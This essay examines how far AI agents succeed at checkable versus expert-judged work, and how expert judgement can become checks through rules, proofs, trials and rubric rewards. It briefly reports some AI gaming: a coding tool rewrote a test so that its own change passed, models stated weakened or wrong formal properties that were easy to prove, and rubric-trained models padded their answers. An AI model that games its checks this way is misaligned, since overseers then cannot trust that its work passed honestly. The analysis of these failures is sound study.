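Benchmarks leave out most of what surrounds a task at work, so AI companies' records of their own staff usefully supplement them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

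The rates varied a lot by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The last column is a rough guess based on the description of the work, and OpenAI did not measure it.

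| Work | Agents' success | Could a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Mostly |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Rarely |
| Communication | 69% | Rarely |
| Analysis | 58% | Partly |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | Mostly |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Mostly |
| Creating environments for training and evaluating models | 29% | Partly |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% | Mostly |

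Ease of checking does not appear to be the main influence on success. The agents did almost three times as well on technical questions as on the code in the last row, even though the answers are much harder to check automatically. A program can test whether the code gives the right output and how fast it runs. One likely reason for the gap is that a question can be answered in minutes, while the code has to fit a large system that exists only inside OpenAI. People may also be quicker to call an answer a success than a program that has to work.

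OpenAI's staff still thought they were better than AI at choosing research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one person who worked on the models' initial training said an agent had suggested important ones. Another was confident that they knew better than AI which ideas deserved attention, but not that this would last. These are opinions from people judging their own skills. TechRadar complains that AI's work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix, a claim that is easier to test.

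OpenAI's two sets of rates can be turned into rough time horizons with METR's curve. Treating the shorter tasks as three hours long and the longer ones as six gives these figures:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 80% horizons are uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to. But Naam gets a similar figure for OpenAI, 16 minutes, after allowing for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. For Google's internal tasks, he gives about 9 minutes. He calculates that the horizons people infer from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

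Part of that difference comes from how METR times people. Its testers are skilled but new to each task, and someone who already knows the system might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as five hours could therefore count as half an hour at OpenAI. Even if the full factor of ten applied, the benchmark horizons would still be three or four times too long. OpenAI also warns that staff may have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would make progress look slower than it was.

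### Whether checkability causes the gap

AI can score higher on checkable work than on expert-judged work even if checkability has no effect. For example, an AI might succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 30% of twenty-hour tasks, whoever judges them. If three-quarters of the checkable tasks are short but only a quarter of the expert-judged ones are, it will score 67.5% on the checkable tasks and 42.5% on the others, a 25-point difference due entirely to task length.

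Length is only one possible cause. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of time horizons, points out that benchmark tasks usually need little background knowledge, have clear instructions and avoid the messiness of real projects. It says such tasks might overstate AI's ability because anything a program can grade can become training material. That makes it hard for METR to write an automatically graded task that differs much from what AI companies already train on. The newsletter Understanding AI adds that people may disagree about whether someone has done a real piece of work well, which makes any score on it less certain.

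The best first results were 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, released within weeks of each other. Both benchmarks rely on human judges, so checkability can't explain the difference. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects took about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, often needed specialised design software and had to satisfy a client, whereas a GDPval entry only had to look as good as a competitor's.

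Models also did poorly on Epoch AI's test and the NanoGPT speedrun, even though a program can measure the result in both, so an objective score is evidently not enough. But these results fit the argument from training better than they first seem to, because each score required a training run. A developer can't have a model try a million new training methods the way it can have it try a million programming exercises. The property that matters for learning may therefore be how hard a score is to get, and the need for expert judgement is only one of the things that make it hard.

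METR's comparison of tests with maintainers' judgments is the best controlled, because both judged the same changes. It shows that passing tests overstates how good AI-written code is. It doesn't show that AI is worse at work without tests, because all of the tasks had tests. These would be two different gaps, though many reports treat them as one. A company could close the gap between test results and code quality by writing better tests, but that might not improve AI's performance on work without tests.

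A better experiment would vary the suspected causes separately. Researchers could collect 400 tasks and divide them into eight groups of 50, covering every combination of short or long, clear or vague, and easy or hard to check by machine. Experts would grade all the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. Comparing the 200 tasks that are easy to check with the 200 that are hard to check would reveal any difference of about 10 points or more. Length and vagueness couldn't explain the difference, because both sets would have the same mix of short, long, clear and vague tasks. If each result got two reviews of 109 minutes, as long as a review took in GDPval, and experts charged $150 an hour, grading the AI's work would cost about $220,000, roughly the cost of the median OpenAI researcher's AI use over three months at October's prices.

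To test how much background knowledge matters, researchers could give the AI everything the human expert knew, such as old emails and earlier designs, in half of its attempts at the same tasks. If scores rose sharply in those attempts, much of what looks like poor judgement would be missing information. Missing information might also explain the models' low scores at connecting components in architecture, but the experiment would work less well there because much of what an architect knows about a company isn't in any document.

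Even this experiment would show only that models are worse at work that is hard to check, not why. To test whether the lack of automatic scores is the reason, a developer would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same number of scores, one using scores from a program and the other using scores from experts. If both copies improved equally, the problem would be the shortage of scores, which developers could fix by paying experts for more. If the copy trained on experts' scores improved less, the cause would be something about the scores themselves, such as noise.

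### A widening gap or a delay

People draw opposite conclusions about the future from this evidence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving fast, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine its effects. Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

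The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, a view shared by everyone who worked on its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match those researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi is less confident, putting the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

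Both shorter forecasts rely on evidence from work that is easy to check. Patel was impressed by AI's progress in mathematics, and his argument assumes that other fields will follow. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The most detailed public evidence of such a speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warning that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

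Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic says the report "is missing too much".

The acceleration could be real even if AI has little research judgement. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was helping them rather than making discoveries by itself. By Brooks's arithmetic, AI could double the pace by taking over half the work, without choosing any research directions. But if choosing directions and judging results took up 20% of researchers' effort, automating everything else could make them at most five times as fast. To speed them up further, or to replace the best researchers as the AI Futures Project expects, AI would have to do that 20% too.

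Whether AI will soon do expert-judged work well depends on whether it is falling further behind on that work or improving at the same rate as on checkable work, with a delay. The gap in hours can grow in either case. Suppose AI has a time horizon of 16 hours on checkable work and 1 hour on expert-judged work, and both double every four months. After a year, the horizons are 128 and 8 hours, so the gap has grown from 15 hours to 120, but expert-judged work is still 16 months behind. If its horizon doubled only every eight months, it would reach just under 3 hours in that year, and the delay would grow from 16 months to 22.

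OpenAI's figures support either side, depending on how reliable the AI has to be. The 50% horizon calculated from them grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam also finds that it grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. So agents now succeed at some longer tasks but have not become much more reliable on short ones. That is enough for a researcher who can quickly discard failed attempts, but much less useful to a company that needs an architect to identify them.

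## Turning expert judgement into checks

An architect can sometimes turn part of their judgement into a check that other people or machines can repeat. Cook's *Automation and Validation* repeats the saying that you can automate whatever you can validate. If that is true, the payments company could get more out of AI by making bad designs easier to spot, even without a better model.

The table lists five questions from a review of the company's design, with the best available way to answer each without asking an architect every time.

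| Question | Best available check | What an expert still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Does any service use another service's database directly? | A rule that a program applies to every change | Whether the rule is a good one |
| Can the system charge a customer twice for one payment? | A proof about a model of the design | Whether the model matches the real system |
| Will the system answer 600 payments a second within 500 milliseconds, even when a machine fails? | A trial with simulated payments | Which failures to simulate |
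| Does the proposal deal properly with the main risks? | An expert's written criteria, applied by an AI judge | Which risks matter to this company |
| Are the boundaries between services in the right places for the next two years? | None, though a trial can help | Most of it |

### Rules that a program can run

Software architects call an automatic check on some property of a design a fitness function. The name comes from evolutionary computing, in which a program generates many candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score best. Rebecca Parsons and Neal Ford helped bring the idea into software architecture. When they discuss it on a podcast from the consultancy Thoughtworks, Parsons says the most important thing about a fitness function is that two people will never disagree about whether the software passes. So a fitness function can't just require code to be "maintainable", but it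 can set a limit of 20 on cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no decisions in a piece of code plus one.

The payments company could write its rule about databases like this:

```
for each service S:
    for each database D that S opens:
        if D does not belong to S:
            block the change
            report "S must ask the owner of D for this data"
```

A program can run this check in seconds whenever an engineer or an AI agent proposes a change, so the architect no longer has to look for the fault. Ford has found AI very good at turning pseudocode like this into working checks in Java and other languages, which means the architect only has to state the rule.

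Choosing a good rule is harder. The accounts service could offer a command that runs any query on its database, which would let the other services read any of its data without breaking the rule above. Similarly, a programmer can split a function with 29 decisions (a complexity of 30) into three functions, each with a complexity of 11 or less. All three pass, but the code may be no easier to understand.

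Some fitness functions only alert an expert that something needs review. Parsons describes a lawyer who wanted to know when any open-source project her company used changed its licence. The developers set up a program that computed a short fingerprint of every licence file each time they built the software, and emailed the lawyer if a fingerprint had changed. The program can't determine whether the new terms are harmful, but if the company uses 500 projects and five change their terms in a year, the lawyer has to read only five licences.

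Parsons says that companies should also revise their rules as technology, regulations and customers' expectations change. Someone also has to protect the rules from the tools they check. Ken Mugrage, the podcast's host, once had an AI tool restructure some code and expected a test to fail, but it passed because the tool had also rewritten the test.

### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification goes further than a rule or a test by proving that a program has some property for every possible input. Testing every input is infeasible, because even a 40-byte input has about 10⁹⁶ possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

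Proofs like this used to take experts years, so only a few critical programs had them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see if it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem restated the expected result of each test as a property of the compiled program. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked them.

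Claude's no-crash proofs took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers wrote into the code). This guarantee assumes a single-threaded program on a particular type of processor, with a simplified model of Linux.

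The project could cover so many libraries partly because hardly anyone wants a program to crash, so nobody had to work out what each library was for. The proofs therefore leave most of each library's purpose unchecked. An image library that turned every photograph into a black square could still satisfy the property, unless the original test checked the picture. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a precise job, and a user interface to the car's seat, which no formula can define as good.

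In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel checks proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Cook thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than to end up with an error in the proof itself. While working for Amazon's drone programme, he looked into collision-avoidance software that came with a formal proof. The proof assumed, among other things, that two aircraft were flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude.

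*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives two examples of how AI can prove the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in experts being needed, but the examples are convincing. In one, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that keeps matching copies on several machines. Claude more or less reproduced the description from a research paper on the general method Etcd uses. Claude's version passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the real program.

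In the other example, researchers gave an AI system the false algebra step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" to translate into Lean. The right answer is 3² × 5 = 45. The system declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Rewarding a model for finished proofs may make this worse, because a weakened statement is easier to prove.

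AI can find many more bugs when an expert correctly states the rule a program should obey. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its Mythos 5 model on 21 known bugs in older software. Given only the code, the model found 11 bugs by reviewing it and 8 by writing informal proofs. When the researchers also supplied the rule for each program, it found 20 by review and 21 by proof. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of an expert's help, since the researchers already knew which rule each bug broke. Someone looking for unknown bugs would have to guess which rules to state.

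Engineers can also verify a design before anyone builds it. According to Thoughtworks, Amazon's cloud business has done this for parts of its DynamoDB database using TLA+, a language for describing systems. For the payments company, an engineer would list the steps the services can take, and a program would explore every possible sequence of them. In one sequence, the card service charges the customer but its reply gets lost. The checkout assumes the charge failed and requests it again, so the customer pays twice.

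The usual remedy is to number every payment and have the card service refuse a number it has already charged. The program can then confirm that no order of events in the model leads to charging the same payment twice. But a system that never charged anyone would also pass, so the engineer has to add a requirement that every accepted payment eventually leads to a charge. Someone who knows card networks also has to say whether a network might repeat a charge by itself, because the proof won't reveal that possibility if the model leaves it out.

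Comparing a formal statement with what people intended is easiest when the intention is already written down. In Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, AI agents write the proofs, and people focus on reviewing the main properties and the formal versions of published cryptographic standards. The payments company has no published standard for what it needs. Even with a written description, the comparison can take work. Anthropic's FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular reply, exists as a paper, a formal description and running code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the three agree, so someone has to check the formal statements by hand.

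### Trials instead of forecasts

Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. A trial lets them observe some of these problems. The payments company can run the simulated-payment test described earlier instead of relying on the architect's forecast about the 500-millisecond limit, and any manager can read the result.

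The company can also try a new version on a small share of real customers, which reveals common, visible faults much better than rare ones. At 100 payments a second, the company handles 8.64 million payments a day, so a 1% trial covers 86,400 of them. Suppose the old version fails on 0.10% of payments and the new one on 0.15%. The company would expect about 130 failures in a day's trial instead of 86. Random variation would typically be about 9 failures, so one day is enough to reveal the difference. But a fault that affects one payment in a million would appear in the trial only about once every 12 days.

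When a company replaces an old program, it can run both versions on the same inputs and investigate any difference in the outputs. The old program then serves as the oracle, so its mistakes count as correct answers.

A trial can detect unfairness even when no one understands its cause. Parsons suggests giving a credit-scoring program pairs of invented applicants who are identical except for, say, their sex. If the program offers the man more credit, it discriminates. The expert's job is to think of the likely sources of bias.

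Cheap AI programming also makes it possible to test how a design would handle some future changes. To compare two ways of dividing its software into services, the payments company could take 20 features that customers requested over the past two years, have AI agents add each one to both designs, and count how many require changes to more than one service. Suppose 5 of the 20 do under the first design and 9 under the second. If each change that involves more than one service takes an extra day, as before, 80 changes a week would require 20 extra days of work under the first design and 36 under the second.

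I would trust that count more than an architect's impression, but using it means assuming that requests over the next two years will resemble those of the last two. An architect who knows the company plans to enter three new countries could add features to the list that no customer has asked for yet. The company would still have to forecast what customers will want, but not how well the design will cope.

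### Expert criteria as training rewards

Neither a trial nor a proof can show whether a written proposal deals properly with the main risks. Someone has to read it. An expert can make that reading more repeatable by writing a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for scoring the work. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions. Their method works as follows:

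1. For each question, a strong model writes 7 to 20 criteria, usually based on a reference answer that stands in for an expert's guidance. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. An AI judge decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. The algorithm combines those decisions into a reward and makes answers with above-average rewards more probable, as it does with automatic checks.

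The simplest way to compute the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9. With a single criterion, "matches the known answer", the formula becomes the ordinary reward for a mathematics problem.

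A rubric for the payments proposal might have two essential criteria: estimating the yearly outage and considering how fast the company will grow. Explaining how staff will repair mismatched records could be important, and a diagram optional. The pitfall could be an unstated assumption that services fail independently. The weights add up to 3.9. A proposal that ignores growth but meets every other criterion scores 2.9/3.9, or about 0.74, the same as one that leaves out only the repairs and the diagram. An architect would probably object much more to the first, since growth may decide which design is better.

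Weights fixed in advance can't express everything like that. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10.

They tested the method on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which was small even by 2025 standards.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
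|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| An AI judge's mark, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| An AI judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A model given a good answer to work from could write criteria about as useful as people's. Without one, the score was almost 4 points lower, so expert knowledge still helped, but the experts didn't have to write the criteria. HealthBench favours rubric training because it also scores answers against rubrics, but rubric training also beat training with an unguided AI judge on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% in relative terms.

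A rubric that used the same criteria for every question did worse because it missed what mattered in each case. Needing different criteria for each question limits how much a buyer can save. An AI developer can reuse an expert's answer throughout a long training run, but for a company commissioning a single design, an approved reference answer would already be the design it wanted to buy.

Rubrics can also provide more information than a pass or fail. Keles gives the example of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors, but a failed check doesn't show how to improve the answer. With a rubric, one imperfect proposal can score 0.74 and another 0.5, and the model can learn from the difference. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study in which training with both automatic checks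 for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than training with either alone.

More recent methods change the rubric as the model learns. *MetaRubric* (2026) revised 45% of the criteria for its HealthBench training and 61% for a set of dental questions. Scores rose from 8.83 to 13.02 on HealthBench-Hard, a more difficult selection, and from 20.59 to 26.35 on a dental test. These gains are substantial for a change to the criteria, though both scores are still low.

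### How far AI judges agree with experts

A rubric saves experts' time only if something other than an expert can apply it. Developers can give a general-purpose model the rubric and ask for a score. They can also train a judge on experts' past verdicts, as they do with reward models.

Gunjal and colleagues tested judge models on pairs of medical answers. Each pair contained an answer that practitioners had approved and a version of it that the researchers had deliberately made worse. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often with a rubric than without, and the smallest judges improved most. A small judge with good criteria can therefore do some of the work of a larger one. But spotting a deliberately worsened answer may be easier than choosing between two genuine attempts with different weaknesses.

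Agreement was only moderate for both GDPval's automated grader and the judge of architecture diagrams described earlier. Tolmach and Klaus cite a 2026 study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in formal specifications. None of these results shows that an AI judge could approve a payments system by itself.

AI judges also have known biases. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that changing the order of two answers could change a judge's verdict, and that padding an answer could make a judge prefer it. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models tended to rate their own writing above other text that people considered equally good. Developers can reduce the effect of order by running every comparison both ways. Length bias is harder to correct because longer answers are sometimes better.

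Ford describes a cheaper way to monitor quality, in which a team runs some of an inexpensive model's work through a more expensive model and compares the results. The comparison shows whether the cheap model is an adequate substitute, but not whether the expensive one is right.

### When the check becomes the target

If these methods keep improving, perhaps every expert judgement will eventually become a check. In *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact*, Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg (2026) describe a future in which companies have written down their whole engineering process as documents and instructions for AI agents. "Engines" built from these would turn customers' requests directly into software, and engineers would maintain the engines. Three of the four senior practitioners they interviewed rated the scenario 5 out of 5 for plausibility, though a 5 meant only that it could happen. The fourth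 gave it 2, believing that some of what engineers know could never be put into words.

A check can test the result of an expert's work without containing the expert's knowledge. A gauge, for example, can test a mechanic's adjustments without capturing how the mechanic made them. Tacit knowledge is therefore an obstacle mainly when nobody can observe the result, as with choosing boundaries that will suit customers in two years.

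A more serious problem is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. For example, if a developer rewards a model for the number of risks its proposals discuss, the model can learn to list trivial ones.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) showed how bonuses for measured work can harm work that nobody measures. In one version of their model, a worker is content to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they divide them between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. On a fixed salary, the worker divides the hours as the employer asks. With even a small bonus for the measured task, they spend all their time on it. Suppose a design's value is x × y, where x is the hours spent on speed, which the employer can measure, and y is the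 hours spent on making the design easy to change, which the employer can't. Splitting 10 hours evenly gives a value of 25, and spending all 10 on speed gives 0. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when the unmeasured task is essential, the employer may do best to offer no bonus.

AI developers can't copy that solution. A salaried architect may still care about doing good work, but a model that gets the same reward for every attempt learns nothing from its attempts. Developers can instead stop training before the neglected qualities deteriorate too far, or find a way to measure them. Both options require somebody to notice which qualities the rubric omits.

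Rubrics may especially encourage padding. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), about 90% of the researchers' own criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% for leaving something out. A model can meet more of the inclusion criteria by writing more. The same patterns appeared on HealthBench but were weaker, and there 22.5% of the criteria concerned things to leave out. This suggests that more criteria of that kind would help.

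If an AI judge shares the blind spots of the model it assesses, training the model with that judge can lower the proportion of bad work the judge catches. Suppose 300 of 1,000 designs are bad. The judge catches 90% of the 240 with ordinary flaws, but only 10% of the 60 with a mistake that it tends to make too. Overall, it catches 222 of the 300, or 74%. The developer then trains the model with this judge, and the number of designs with ordinary flaws falls to 24, while the 60 with the shared mistake remain. The judge now catches only about 28 of the 84 bad designs, or 33%.

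The designs have improved a great deal, and the judge detects each type of flaw exactly as well as before. But anyone relying on the 74% measured before training would trust the judge's approval far too much. A second judge based on the same model would probably miss most of the same flawed designs.

### Whether revision can keep up

Supporters of these methods can reply that people can rewrite a criterion that has stopped working, and that AI can help. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes a method in which a strong model compares pairs of answers during training, works out what makes one better and adds that to the rubric. In *MetaRubric*, revising the criteria throughout training mattered more than the final criteria. A model trained from the start with the final rubric achieved only 5% of the gain on HealthBench-Hard and 21% of the gain on the dental test. A likely reason is that the useful criteria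 depend on which mistakes the model is currently making.

Judges also improve along with the models they assess. In Anthropic's test of the 21 old bugs, when the models had to infer the rules from the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1, Opus 4.5 found 5 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newer models remembered some of the bugs from training, but of the nine that no model remembered, the three found 0, 1 and 5. So models are getting better at working out what a program is supposed to do without being told.

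This is a good reply to the claim that checks inevitably decay, but it doesn't remove the need for evidence from outside the loop. If a judge and a model both believe that an unnecessarily complicated design is good, comparing more of the model's proposals may never reveal the mistake. Somebody has to learn of it from an expert, a customer or how the system performs.

That evidence can be fairly cheap when there are many designs. In the example above, if the judge never rejected a good design, it would approve all 916 good ones and about 56 bad ones. An expert who could recognise the flaw and reviewed 50 randomly chosen approved designs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. At $1,200 a review, this would cost $60,000, or $60 for each of the 1,000 designs. The developer could then add the flaw to the rubric and check every design for it. Experts would still be needed, but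 only to review one design in 20.

A company with only one payments system can't rely on sampling, and it also has to keep deciding what its checks should require. Parsons says that a trade-off such as the one between variety and output on a production line is a business decision that an architect shouldn't make alone. The same is true of the payments company's limit of 300 minutes of outages a year. If a large new customer can tolerate only 100 minutes, a system with 250 will keep passing the check until someone lowers the limit.

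## When the work outgrows its judges

A company can keep its checks up to date only while someone competent has time to look at the results. AI can make that harder by producing more work than experts can read, producing work they can't follow, and taking over the routine jobs in which people used to become experts.

### More work than anyone can read

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. For 2027, STOC lists 1,665, and a committee of 99 people chooses among them. If the committee wrote three reviews of every paper, each member's load would rise from 24 reviews to 50. Submissions are growing even faster in machine learning. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* puts submissions to ICLR, one of that field's main conferences, at 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and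 60,000 for 2027.

Reviewers are usually authors too, so a conference that attracts twice as many competent authors can also recruit twice as many reviewers. But STOC's committee thinks AI has made it much easier to solve an important open problem without understanding it. Someone who submits a solution they don't understand may be no use as a reviewer.

A proof used to be good evidence that its author understood it, because few people could have written it otherwise. STOC's new rules are meant to provide that evidence in another way. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Authors must give their names, and the conference makes every submission public, which discourages half-finished drafts and lets reviewers use AI models without breaching confidentiality. Everyone may use AI but should disclose it. An author must also explain each paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video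 Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch the video, but allow them to reject even a technically strong paper for a poor talk.

The video rule works mainly by making submission take more effort. Somebody who generated five papers overnight would have to learn five proofs well enough to present them. But a video tests the author more than the paper. A fluent speaker can present a mistaken proof, and an important result can be rejected because its author presents it poorly. STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, so nobody knows yet how well the rules work.

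Maruccia (2026) reports that the paper repository arXiv now bans authors for a year if they leave clear signs of unchecked AI text in a paper, such as a chatbot's offer to make changes. This filter takes less work and catches careless authors, but anyone who tidies up the text first will get past it.

Software security has had a similar problem for longer. Many projects pay a "bug bounty" to people who report vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. One of these projects was curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, says that more than 15% of reports once described a real vulnerability, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. According to Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles*, a French news report, volunteers spent 30 minutes to 3 hours on each false report. If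 one report in 20 was real, they spent about 10 to 57 hours on false reports for each real one.

Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026. HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, later paused its Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, the "vast majority" of them invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

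The reports sent to curl then got much better, and the workload still grew. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that false AI reports have practically disappeared since the spring. One reason may be that curl no longer pays for reports, so people gain less by sending in ones they haven't checked. But the Swedish news report *Nödrop*, in Elektroniktidningen, says that curl went from one report every 50 hours in 2025 to one a day in 2026. Stenberg (2026) says in *Daniel's week* that curl received about 10 a day over several days in October.

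Good reports also take longer to assess. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says each one takes hours to days to assess, whereas the repair is usually quick. If each report took four hours, ten a day would keep five people busy full-time.

The curl project has responded by sharing the work more widely and limiting it. Since 26 October, people have had to report minor vulnerabilities in public so that anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026) admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time. The project also lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at once, and it has become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

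More work to review should raise reviewers' pay where companies buy reviews. Many conference reviewers and open-source maintainers are unpaid, so a shortage of reviewers leads to queues and exhaustion instead. Higher prices also give companies a reason to check less. If demand doubled the price of reviewing a payments design from $1,200 to $2,400, a company would save money on average by skipping the review whenever the failure rate was below about 5%, up from 2.6%. Some companies would stop checking even though AI's designs hadn't improved.

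### Results too hard to follow

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. A mathematician who read 20 pages every working day would need about 12 years to finish it.

Lean's users needed one day to confirm that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

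1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two separate tools compared the final theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

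Only the first check needed a number theorist's judgement, and it was finished before the proof arrived. That helps explain why checking the proof took a day, whereas people were still arguing four weeks later about OpenAI's newly written statement of the Connes conjecture.

A rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo became public within hours of Alpöge's. Masullo wrote the 900-page draft without AI, and people can read it. Mathematicians are still working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. They have already confirmed Alpöge's proof, although nobody can read it.

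But confirming a proof doesn't explain it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". It also quotes Terence Tao, who wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", such as refereeing a result, explaining it and finding the right proof. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to give people understanding, so the AI's result isn't a proof.

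As with Pluto, that is partly a decision about how to use a word, and it doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true. How useful the proof is depends on what people wanted it for. A number theorist whose own theorem assumed the hypothesis can now drop the assumption, but one who hoped the proof would reveal new methods has gained little so far from its 17 million lines.

Experts can catch up, and AI can help them. OpenAI's models also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard problems. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who first proposed the conjecture. She then gave talks on it. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson thinks she probably understands the proof as well as anyone. He is her husband, but her talks are some evidence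 that he is right. However, it took a group of leading experts to understand this one proof, and OpenAI released hundreds of results.

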